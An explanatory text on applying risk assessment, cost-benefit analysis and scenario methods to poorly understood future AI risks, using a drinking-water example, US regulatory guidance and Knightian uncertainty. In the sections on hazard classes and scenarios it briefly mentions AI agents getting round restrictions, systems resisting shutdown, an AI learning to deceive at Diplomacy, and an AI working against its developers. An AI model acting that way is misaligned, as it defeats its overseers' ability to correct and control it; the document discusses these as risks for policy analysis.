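# Risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis for future AI risks that are only partly understood

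## What risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis are

Governments use risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a dangerous activity needs a rule and how strict that rule should be. Risk assessment identifies hazards (things that could cause harm) and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Cost-benefit analysis compares the possible responses, including doing nothing, by adding up what society would gain and lose under each, usually in money.

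Both procedures developed in areas such as pesticides, drinking water and vehicle safety, where regulators could often study harm that had already occurred. They suit artificial intelligence (AI) less well because many of the harms that worry lawmakers have not happened, the technology changes within months, and the benefits that a rule might delay are as hard to estimate as the harms it might prevent. How far the two procedures can still guide a decision depends on what each requires.

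### The four steps of a risk assessment

The usual scheme for health risks comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still organises its work on chemicals around the committee's four steps. An invented case, in which a solvent has leaked into the drinking water of seven million people, shows how the steps fit together.

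Hazard identification establishes whether the substance can cause harm at all. Suppose factory workers who handled the solvent developed liver cancer more often than other workers, and laboratory rats exposed to it developed liver cancer more often than unexposed rats. The solvent is then a hazard, although nobody knows yet whether the amount in the water is enough to cause harm.

Dose-response assessment relates the amount a person takes in to the likelihood and severity of the effect. For example, studies might indicate a lifetime cancer risk of 0.05 for each milligram of solvent swallowed daily per kilogram of body weight. Toxicologists often have to estimate such a number by extrapolating from high doses in animals to low doses in people, and the curve they choose can change the result considerably.

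Exposure assessment estimates the dose. The water contains 0.07 milligrams of solvent per litre, and a 70-kilogram adult drinks two litres a day, so the dose is 0.07 × 2 ÷ 70 = 0.002 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The EPA's definition of this step also covers estimates of future exposure to a chemical that has not yet been released. This is the closest the scheme comes to assessing a technology still in development, but the assessor still has a known substance to test.

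Risk characterisation combines the results of the earlier steps. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.002 gives a lifetime risk of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Among seven million people, that means 700 cancers over a 70-year lifetime, or ten a year. The assessor also has to report how they reached the figure, which assumptions and uncertainties remain, and which policy choices someone will have to make. Here the assumptions would include that results in rats apply to people and that everyone drinks two litres.

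The finding of ten cancers a year does not settle whether anyone should pay for filters. The 1983 committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment separate from risk management, the choice of what to do. It treated them as "two distinct elements", according to EPA's *NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm*. Some decisions follow from the risk assessment without any weighing of costs. For example, the EPA will not allow a pesticide that fails its safety standard once the agency has considered every appropriate way of reducing the risk. Where the law sets no such standard, regulators usually turn to cost-benefit analysis.

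### The parts of a cost-benefit analysis

The analysis starts from a baseline, which is a forecast of how the world would develop without the rule, including whatever would have changed anyway. If the water companies already planned to replace their wells in three years, the analysis could credit the rule with only three years of cleaner water. This example assumes that the companies have no such plans and that every cancer is fatal, so without the rule ten people a year will die for the next ten years.

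The next step is to identify the alternatives. A basic filter removes half the solvent and costs $200 million to install across the region. A stronger one removes 90% and costs $500 million. Both last ten years and cost nothing to run. If we ignore the delay between drinking the water and falling ill, the basic filter prevents five deaths a year and the stronger one prevents nine.

Analysts then sort the effects into costs and benefits. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, suggests treating the resources needed to carry out a rule as costs and its outcomes, such as fewer deaths, as benefits. A side effect belongs in the same category as the effect it offsets. If the filters leached something harmful into the water, any resulting illness would count as a reduction in benefits.

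To compare deaths with dollars, an analyst needs a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists infer this value from surveys and from the extra wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs. It applies to small changes in risk across many people, not to the life of a named person. It becomes hard to interpret when the risk is large, since a person facing near-certain death might give up everything they own to escape it.

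At $10 million per death avoided, the basic filter yields $50 million of benefits a year and the stronger one $90 million. The cost is paid today, but the benefits arrive over a decade. Discounting converts future sums into their value today. An amount V that arrives in t years is worth V ÷ (1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate. For example, $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at a 3% discount rate and about $1,150 at 7%.

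Economists disagree about the right discount rate. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) contrasts two ways of choosing it. The US government has traditionally used market interest rates as a rough benchmark. The Ramsey approach derives the rate from a model of economic growth as r = ρ + ηg, where ρ measures how strongly people prefer the present to the future simply because it is sooner, g is the long-run growth rate, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. The UK government uses ρ = 1.5%, η = 1.0 and g = 2.0%, which gives r = 1.5% + 1.0 × 2.0% = 3.5%.

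Net benefits are the discounted benefits minus the discounted costs. For the two filters, in millions of dollars, they come out as follows:

| Option | Cost today | Benefits at 3% | Net benefits at 3% | Benefits at 7% | Net benefits at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic filter | 200 | 427 | 227 | 351 | 151 |
| Stronger filter | 500 | 768 | 268 | 632 | 132 |

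Either filter is better than doing nothing, but the choice between them depends on the discount rate. The stronger filter costs an extra $300 million and prevents four more deaths a year. Preventing those deaths is worth $341 million at a 3% discount rate, but only $281 million at 7%.

The example also treats the hazard as certain. Suppose instead that toxicologists give only an even chance that the solvent causes cancer in people. The analyst would then use expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Every benefit in the table would halve. At 3%, the basic filter would still have a net benefit of $13 million, but the stronger filter, which was the recommended option when the hazard was treated as certain, would lose $116 million. The analyst can calculate this only because the toxicologists were able to give a probability.

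### Who has to use them

In the United States, the general duty to weigh costs against benefits comes from presidential orders. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 directed agencies to regulate only where the economic benefits outweighed the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*). President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still requires federal agencies to assess the costs, benefits and other effects of their major regulations. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the drafts. The order applies to agencies and not to Congress, so a federal AI statute would not need this analysis, but major rules that agencies issued under the statute would.

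OMB's instructions to agencies are in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB tells agencies to use discount rates of 7% and 3% and to concentrate on effects within the United States, reporting effects abroad separately. OMB issued a revision in November 2023. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) lists the changes, and a similarly titled journal article, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, gives the new default discount rate as 2.0%.

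The revision allowed agencies to count effects worldwide in some cases and to give more weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer people. Under its recommended formula, a dollar counts about 2.6 times (2^1.4) as much for someone with half another person's income. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for OMB, objected that such weights combine efficiency and fairness in a single figure, and wanted agencies to present the unweighted result first.

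The revision also dropped the presumption of risk neutrality, under which a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. This change was less noticeable but may have mattered more for AI, because much of the concern about advanced AI is about small chances of very large losses. An analyst who is allowed to treat those as worse than their expected value can justify stricter rules. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) says that the revision as a whole would generally make the analysis more supportive of regulation, which helps explain why opponents of strict regulation disliked it.

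The new text applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. In February 2026, Cordes still described the 2003 Circular as the operative guidance. The wider mandate was evidently still in effect in November 2026, when Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, relayed two tax scholars' argument for an exemption from it.

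The duty now covers more agencies. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) brings historically independent regulators under Executive Order 12866, including the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency. But the analysis has lost some of its influence over what agencies do. The January 2025 order requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from old ones. The offset calculation excludes benefits, however large they are. Fraas and colleagues add that the administration has told agencies to repeal or trim rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. The ten-for-one order exempts national security regulations, which may leave room for some AI rules.

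Graham and Noe (2026) argue in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* that courts are pushing the other way, because judges increasingly expect agencies to show that a rule does more good than harm. Both served at OIRA and favour the trend, but the cases they cite are real. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held that "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good". In 2026 a federal court in Texas threw out a merger-notification rule, partly because the Federal Trade Commission had not adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. An agency that justified an AI regulation by benefits it could not quantify would run a similar risk. Robinson points out, however, that the analyses of many major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates, and that some contain no quantitative estimate of benefits.

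The European Union and the United Kingdom publish comparable documents called impact assessments. The European Commission prepares them for legislative proposals with significant expected effects, so the analysis comes before the law itself. EU assessments also compare options with a baseline, but they give analysts more room to describe or score effects without putting a monetary value on them. UK departments follow the American approach more closely. They express effects in money and use the 3.5% discount rate.

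### What both tools need as inputs

Apart from the values that convert effects into money, the solvent example ran on five inputs:

- a list of the harms that could occur (liver cancer);
- a probability for each harm (one in 10,000 over a lifetime);
- a severity for each harm (death);
- the effect of the rule, including its cost (a filter that removes 50% or 90% of the solvent for a known price);
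- a baseline (ten deaths a year for ten years without a rule).

All five are weaker for future AI, and some are missing. The list of harms is incomplete because developers and users keep finding new things that AI systems can do. Probabilities are the most obvious gap. Analysts can count recorded cases of fraud committed with today's systems, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no frequency, and where nobody can assign a probability, the situation is one of Knightian uncertainty. There is also no agreed equivalent of the dose, a measurable quantity of AI that predicts how much harm will follow. Estimates of severity range from modest financial losses to the death of most of humanity, and a value of a statistical life derived from small individual risks was never meant for the upper end of that range. Engineers can measure what a filter removes, but nobody can yet state by what percentage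 a safety test or a licence would reduce the chance of a disaster. A regulator may be able to estimate the paperwork and staff that a rule requires, but not the medicines or productivity gains that it might delay. The baseline can also change, since companies may adopt or drop safeguards without a rule, and competitors abroad may build the same systems whatever one country decides.

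## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The solvent calculation required a probability, which toxicologists could supply. An analyst without a probability may still know the range it lies in, or at least what could go wrong. Economists and philosophers have a separate name for each of these states of knowledge, and a tool that works in one can fail in another.

### One urn, five states of knowledge

Imagine an urn that holds 100 balls. A player has to draw one without looking and loses $100 if it is red.

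Suppose the player has counted 30 red balls and 70 black ones. The probability of losing is 30% and the expected loss is $30. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), described two ways of finding such a probability. One is to reason from how the thing is made, as with a fair die or this urn. The other is to count past cases, as insurers do with house fires. Knight used "risk" only for situations where one of these methods works, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word in "risk assessment".

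Now suppose the player has not seen inside the urn, but the person who filled it reliably reports that it holds between 10 and 20 red balls. This is bounded uncertainty. The expected loss is between $10 and $20, and the player knows nothing about where in that range it falls. Settling on 15% as a compromise would add a claim without evidence. The width of the range matters a great deal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, points out that a range from 1.99% to 2% is nearly as good as a single figure, while a range from 1% to 99% is hardly better than none.

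If the player knows only that every ball is red or black, there may be anywhere from zero to a hundred red balls. This is pure Knightian uncertainty, in which the player can name the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Knight thought it common in business. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can't learn much from statistics about other factories, because the situation is too unlike any other. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, considered roulette not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately uncertain. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and when a new invention would become obsolete.

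One option is to treat all the outcomes as equally likely, a rule known as the principle of insufficient reason. Knight himself thought that someone forced to bet on such an urn would have to do this. But the resulting probabilities depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. An analyst who lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives catastrophe a probability of 50%. If the analyst splits "no catastrophe" into "modest harm" and "no harm", the probability of catastrophe drops to 33% on the same evidence.

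Ambiguity concerns how much the player can trust an estimate. Suppose the player draws two balls from the unknown urn and gets one red and one black. The best estimate is now 50%, but it rests on only two draws. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), defined ambiguity as a quality of the information behind an estimate: its amount, type, reliability and consistency. More information does not always reduce ambiguity. If two witnesses have looked inside and one reports 10 red balls and the other 80, the player has more information but good reason to distrust all of it. Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) had described something similar as the "weight" of evidence. In its example, an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls and an urn with unknown proportions both give a probability of one half, but the figure for the first urn has more evidence behind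 it.

In ignorance, the urn may hold colours that nobody has mentioned, with penalties or prizes that nobody has announced. The player cannot assign probabilities because there is no complete list of outcomes. Knight also allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

### Is it a mistake to avoid ambiguity?

Ellsberg asked people to choose between two urns, each holding 100 balls, which could be red or black. One had 50 of each colour, and the other could have any mixture. A player who drew the colour they had bet on won $100. Most people did not mind which colour they bet on, but most preferred the 50-50 urn for a bet on red and also for a bet on black.

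No probability fits both choices. Let p be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. People who prefer the known urn when betting on red seem to think that p is below 0.5. If they also prefer it when betting on black, they seem to think that 1 − p is below 0.5, which means p is above 0.5. Many of them would still choose the known urn if it held only 49 winning balls, so they were willing to give up some chance of winning to avoid ambiguity. Ellsberg's evidence was informal and came partly from fellow economists and statisticians, but *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) reports strong evidence of the same aversion in many other settings.

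The simplest argument against avoiding the unknown urn is that it counts bad possibilities twice. A player's best estimate should already allow for the chance that the urn contains few winning balls, so lowering the urn's value again for that reason is a mistake. The mistake is easier to see in a different bet, where the player draws two balls from one urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and wins if the colours match. With the known urn the chance of winning is 50%. With an urn of 80 red balls and 20 black it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and no mixture gives less than 50%. The unknown urn therefore cannot be worse and is probably better. When experimenters offered this bet for small sums, people often avoided the unknown urn anyway.

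Ellsberg defended the aversion as a form of caution. He proposed scoring each option as

ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value that still seems reasonable),

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the best estimate. Take a player who thinks the unknown urn holds 50 winning balls but could reasonably hold as few as 20. With ρ = 1/4, the urn scores 0.25 × $50 + 0.75 × $20 = $27.50, against $50 for the known urn. If sampling raises ρ to 3/4, the score rises to $42.50, although the best estimate has not moved. The rule favours options whose value does not depend heavily on a guess. Ellsberg acknowledged that it also favours familiar arrangements over innovations, sometimes even when the familiar arrangement is very risky.

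Farber gives a better reason to think that ambiguity aversion can be sensible outside the laboratory. A player in an experiment can be sure that the urn contains only the colours on offer and that the prize is real, but a regulator with two conflicting models of a hazard has no similar assurance. The conflict suggests that nobody understands the process, in which case both models may be wrong. As Farber puts it, there may be green balls in the urn, or the promised payment may never arrive. A regulator who dislikes an ambiguous option is then responding to the possibility of ignorance, which the best estimate leaves out.

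For AI, Farber's argument carries more weight than the laboratory bets, because forecasters disagree about how the technology works and how it will develop. But it does not automatically favour strict rules. A ban on a medical AI system leaves the disease's death rate at its familiar level, and under Ellsberg's rule that familiarity would count in the ban's favour even if the system would have saved many lives. A new licensing regime can also have effects that nobody has modelled.

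### The claim that uncertainty does not exist

Some economists would reject most of these distinctions. The statistician Leonard Savage built on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that a person's bets reveal how likely they think an event is. Regulators' spending decisions can be read in the same way. If an agency would spend $10 million, but not $20 million, on a safeguard that is certain to prevent a possible $1 billion loss, it is acting as if the loss had a probability of between 1% and 2%, whether or not anyone there has written that down. Milton Friedman followed Savage and called Knight's distinction invalid. In his view, economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

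Savage's method works only for people whose choices obey certain axioms. Ellsberg challenged the most important one, the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. His test used an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. The principle implies that they should still prefer red if yellow also pays out under both options, but the same people then choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". They know that 60 balls win with "black or yellow", while "red or yellow" could have anywhere from 30 to 90 winning balls.

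Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms or said they would. Savage violated them when Ellsberg tested him, and he stood by his choices after thinking them over. Friedman's claim is therefore doubtful as a description of how people behave, but it is more defensible as advice. A regulator has to act, and every action implies some weighting of the outcomes. Putting a number on that weighting lets other people check whether it is consistent across decisions.

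The political theorist Jon Elster replied that a probability can be easy to obtain and still be useless. A political scientist could probably be persuaded to state the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on it. Sunstein similarly points out that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strangers imply probabilities, but that this doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. Knight was asking whether there are grounds for assigning a probability, and people or dogs can behave as if they had one without such grounds.

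The reply seems right for regulation. The agency's figure of 1% to 2% comes from its decision, so it cannot help the agency make that decision. A figure stated beforehand could help, but only to the extent that evidence supports it. The same is true of the probabilities that AI experts give in surveys. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer.

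He also concedes that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation. Agencies can often find frequencies, and where they cannot, they can usually defend a range, such as above 1% and below 5%. He adds that there are exceptions and that we are living with some of them. Anyone who says that the probability of an AI harm is simply unknown should therefore first have looked for an upper and a lower limit.

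### Where three AI hazards belong

AI-assisted cybercrime comes closest to risk in Knight's sense. Criminals already use AI to write fraudulent messages and imitate voices, and banks, insurers and police forces hold records of the losses. Analysts therefore have the group of similar cases that Knight's statistical method requires. The records are poor, since many victims never report a fraud and investigators often cannot tell whether the criminal used AI. Knight also warned that statistics alone cannot justify confidence that past proportions will continue, and criminals' tools are changing quickly. Next year's losses from ordinary fraud are a risk with a wide margin of error, while losses five years from now look more like bounded uncertainty. An attack that shut down a country's payment system would need a separate assessment, because records of thousands of small frauds provide little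 evidence about it.

AI help with biological weapons belongs under bounded uncertainty. Analysts can name the outcome, but they have no series of AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate a frequency. However, they can break an attack into steps and test some of them safely, for example by comparing how well beginners with and without AI help perform a harmless laboratory task.

A test can narrow the estimated range of a risk, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose an attempt has to pass three steps, and the estimate for each step applies to people who have completed the earlier ones. Specialists put the chance of passing one step at between 1% and 50% and cannot estimate the other two. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is then between zero and 50%. If a test shows that 20% to 40% of beginners with AI help pass one of the other two steps, the upper limit falls to 0.5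 × 0.4 × 1 = 20%. The lower limit stays at zero because the step with no estimate might still stop everyone.

Those limits hold only if the people and the model in the test resemble those in a real attempt. A determined group may do better than volunteers, and a stronger model may come out a few months later. No laboratory test can measure how many groups would try. Classifying the risk this way is still defensible, because evidence about one step constrains the estimate of the overall risk.

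Loss of control over advanced AI, in which people can no longer correct or shut down a powerful system, is the closest of these hazards to pure Knightian uncertainty. Farber cites "runaway AI" as an example of a catastrophe that may have no precedent. Developers can count smaller incidents in which an AI agent gets round a restriction, and they can test how often a model tries. But nobody has established how often such behaviour would grow into something people could not reverse, so these counts do not yet give a credible range for the probability of the catastrophe. Knowing only that the probability is above zero and below 100% would not help anyone choose between two rules.

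Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, treats catastrophic harms from the most capable models as "unknown unknowns", which would place them under ignorance. This overstates the case, because ignorance in the strict sense covers only harms nobody has thought of yet, and Fry gives examples such as systems that resist being shut down and systems that manipulate public opinion. Fry's criticism of the European Union's AI Act is stronger. The Act sorts systems into categories such as "high risk" and "minimal risk", which implies that someone has estimated likelihoods, and Fry finds it unclear how anyone would calculate them.

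### How a hazard changes class

The same AI model can help a fraudster, advise a would-be poisoner and evade its developer's controls. The classes describe what somebody knows about a particular outcome over a particular period, not a technology as a whole. The same outcome can also fall into different classes for people with different information. Knight imagined two men in front of the same urn, one who knows only that it holds red and black balls and another who knows that there are three red balls for every black one. A developer with unpublished test results and a regulator without them differ in much the same way.

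The same three categories apply to benefits. A company can measure how many hours a coding assistant saves its programmers, so this benefit is close to a risk in Knight's sense, except that the outcome is a gain. The value of medicines that future systems might discover is far less certain, and AI will have some uses that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who demands frequencies for harms but accepts guesses for benefits, or the reverse, will bias the comparison.

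Evidence can turn ignorance about a hazard into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk. Ignorance becomes uncertainty when someone describes a harm that nobody had considered. A test or a physical limit may then rule out some of the possibilities, and if similar incidents keep occurring, analysts can eventually count them. Sunstein sees much of human history as following this progression. It can also reverse, as when a new system lets one criminal do the work of a thousand. Ten years of fraud statistics then become much less useful, and a hazard that insurers could once price becomes uncertain again.

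More evidence can widen the range of an estimate. Keynes observed that new evidence adds weight to a conclusion whether it raises or lowers the probability, and he gave a numerical example in which learning more widened the spread of likely values. A safety test that uncovers an unexpected ability in a model may have the same effect, because the regulator knows more than before but has to take seriously outcomes it had previously dismissed.

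Analysts learned to measure cybercrime risk because criminals robbed many people and each loss was small enough for society to absorb. They cannot collect frequencies in this way for an irreversible loss of control over AI. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of individual steps that could lead to a loss of control and records of smaller failures, and they can gather this evidence only for hazards that someone has already thought of.

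## Identifying AI hazards that have not yet occurred

Hazard identification comes first in a risk assessment because every later step uses the list of possible harms it produces. The expected loss is a sum with one term for each listed harm, so leaving a harm off the list has the same effect on the total as assuming it cannot happen.

Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country $2 billion a year, and there is a 2% chance each year that an AI-assisted attack will shut down the payment system, at a cost of $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion + 0.02 × $100 billion = $4 billion a year, so a rule that prevents both harms for $3 billion a year is worth having. If nobody has thought of the payment attack, the estimated loss is only $2 billion a year and the same rule looks wasteful. Better fraud statistics would not correct this mistake, and critics cannot challenge the probability of the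 attack because the analysis does not include one.

Benefits that nobody has listed also count as zero in a cost-benefit analysis. If a regulator delays an AI system that would have led to an unforeseen treatment, the analysis will not count the harm to patients who go without it.

### Why the list is shorter for drugs

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast new drugs with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Many drugs strain the liver, so a regulator expects that a new one might damage it. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what happens to the patient afterwards, but they don't know how often the new drug causes it at a given dose. Regulators also require trials, which make it more likely that statisticians will have enough cases of injury to analyse.

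According to Carpenter and colleagues, medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make drug injuries countable. Some AI harms may become countable in the same way, and fraud already partly is. But a drug acts on a body with a limited number of organs, whereas a general-purpose model can do harm through any computer it can reach or any person it advises.

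The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that developers observe only the capabilities they test for. For example, an AI system trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy unexpectedly learned to deceive its opponents. Carpenter and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a chatbot of the time made little difference to their plans, but the exercise could not show whether the teams would have found another harmful use for it.

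Past events are an equally incomplete guide. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. An analyst with this habit will keep raising the estimate of the worst case, each time after a disaster.

### What US guidance says about scenarios

Analysts can extend the list through scenario analysis, in which they describe several specific ways that events could unfold and work out the consequences of each, without having to assign probabilities. In Circular A-4, OMB accepts that scientific uncertainty may sometimes limit an agency to presenting "discrete alternative scenarios". The agency should then report results for a range of plausible scenarios, along with any information that helps to judge which is most likely. If the uncertainty could change the conclusion about net benefits, the agency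 should consider doing more research before it regulates.

Farber agrees with OMB that scenarios are an important tool, but complains that the Circular does not explain how to develop them or use the results. An agency could comply with three mild scenarios or three alarming ones, and the choice might decide the outcome. Farber made this complaint in 2022 about the 2003 text, which is now back in force. As a partial remedy, Farber proposes that agencies discuss uncertain outcomes within a framework first developed for environmental impact statements, which many agencies and courts already know how to use.

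### The Atlanta scenario

American insurers already estimate the cost of hypothetical disasters. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $45 billion of insured losses. Insurers had no data for modeling another attack, and many raised their prices for terrorism cover or stopped offering it. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from any attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism.

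The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) gives the program's terms for 2023. The government would pay nothing until insured losses across the industry reached $200 million. Each insurer would then cover its own losses up to 20% of its premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government would pay 80% of anything above that. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million.

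The Act also requires the Treasury to collect data from insurers every year. The latest request is the Treasury Department's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026). Each year's request includes a new hypothetical attack. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, time of day, amounts of explosive and caesium, wind direction and area of contamination. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and medical treatment for workers in the area. They could do this largely by looking up which of their policies covered buildings and employees there.

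Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The proposal has a working precedent, but it covers only part of what a regulator needs. In the Atlanta scenario, the Treasury asked what the attack would cost but not how likely it was. It also asked only about insured losses, which leave out uninsured property and most of the value of the lives lost.

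The programme may also be a poor fit for AI incidents. It can cover terrorism losses under eligible cyber insurance policies, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But the think tank FDD (2026) argues that the programme's framework does not suit cyber risk, and wants a separate federal programme. An accident during AI testing would not be terrorism. The government could still copy the exercise without the insurance scheme, since insurers can estimate the cost of an event that no existing programme covers.

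### From a story to a number

*Dark Speculation* extends the Treasury's exercise by adding probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. If nobody speculates, events leave the unimagined group only by happening. The aim of the method is to imagine them first, in a repeated cycle:

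1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, setting out who acts, in what order and in what circumstances. The agency could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. They have no part in writing the story.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any disasters that have actually occurred.
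4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate, and begins another story.

A useful story includes at least one point where somebody could have prevented the harm. In the paper's example of an AI-assisted attack on a subway, developers could monitor what users ask their models and alert the security services to a suspicious request before the attacker obtains any materials. The exercise can therefore suggest a safeguard even if nobody trusts the probability assigned to the story.

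The mathematics comes from insurance. Let N(t) be the number of catastrophes of some kind in t years, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the loss from each. The total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Both the number of events and the size of each loss are random. In the simplest model, events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year and the average loss per event is ξ, so the expected total loss over t years is λ × t × ξ. For the payment-system attack, λ is 0.02 and ξ is $100 billion, so the expected loss over ten years is 0.02 × 10 × $100 billion = $20 billion. The actual loss in a decade would almost never be close to $20 billion, because the chance of no attack is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, and a single attack would cost about $100 billion.

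Carpenter and colleagues then compare their estimate with that of an analyst who does not speculate systematically. Suppose the scenario writers have described a long power cut as well as the payment-system attack, and the underwriters give the power cut a yearly chance of one in 200 and a cost of $300 billion. The payment-system attack adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss, and the power cut adds $1.5 billion. With the $2 billion of recorded fraud, the total is $5.5 billion, while an analyst who uses only past events estimates $2 billion.

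The paper allows for analysts who would have thought of some disasters anyway. π is the share of the imagined risk that such an analyst already counts. The analyst's estimate differs from the full one by (π − 1) × λ × ξ, summed over the imagined events. With π = 0.4, the difference is −0.6 × $3.5 billion = −$2.1 billion, so the analyst's figure is $3.4 billion a year. If other analysts gradually get better at imagining disasters on their own, organised speculation is worth most in its early rounds.

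### What the model assumes

The algebra shows that leaving out positive numbers produces a smaller total, but not that the larger total is closer to the truth, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the other analyst's error against their own estimate. They allow for mistakes by the underwriters but assume that overestimates and underestimates of the losses cancel out on average.

That assumption matters a great deal. If both imagined disasters are really ten times less likely than the underwriters think, the true expected loss is $2 billion + $0.35 billion = $2.35 billion a year. The estimate from the analyst who counted only past events is then $0.35 billion too low, while the speculative estimate is $3.15 billion too high. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even a biased choice of scenarios improves risk evaluation if it keeps producing new ones. This seems right only if the underwriters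 price those scenarios reasonably well.

The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although the paper acknowledges that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and that damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. Losses can be added up only if the scenarios do not overlap, and if a power cut also shuts down the payment system, part of the loss may be counted twice. The estimate deliberately leaves out slow, continuous harms. A gradual decline in people's ability to tell real from fabricated evidence might do more damage than a sudden attack, but it would not fit a model built around separate disasters.

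Publishing the stories is risky because criminals could learn from them. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system working against its developers might avoid the harmful actions that people had prepared for and choose others. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, but admit that this would make it harder to share and combine what different groups have learned.

### Vivid stories and missing prices

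Detail helps underwriters estimate a loss but makes the probability harder to interpret. An insurer needs the street corner in Atlanta to know which buildings the bomb would damage, but the chance of an attack on that corner at that exact time is practically zero. The underwriter therefore has to decide which wider group of attacks the story represents, perhaps any radiological attack on a large American city, and estimate how often one of those would happen. The details of the story don't determine how wide the group should be, and widening it raises the frequency.

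Detail can make a story seem more likely, although adding a condition can never raise its probability. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which one group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's question included every flood of that kind. Similarly, a regulator could think an AI system is more likely to escape its developers' control after reading a story that includes named companies and dates.

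Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers of disaster stories from the underwriters, who can then read a frightening story sceptically and give it a low frequency. In their model, the method corrects exaggerated fears if the underwriters are sufficiently more sceptical of larger imagined disasters. If the underwriters share the writers' fears, one story can push the estimate past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay the technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to balance it. Separation stops writers from judging their own stories, but the underwriters still read the same vivid text. An agency could test whether the vividness affects their estimates by giving some of them a one-line summary instead and comparing the answers.

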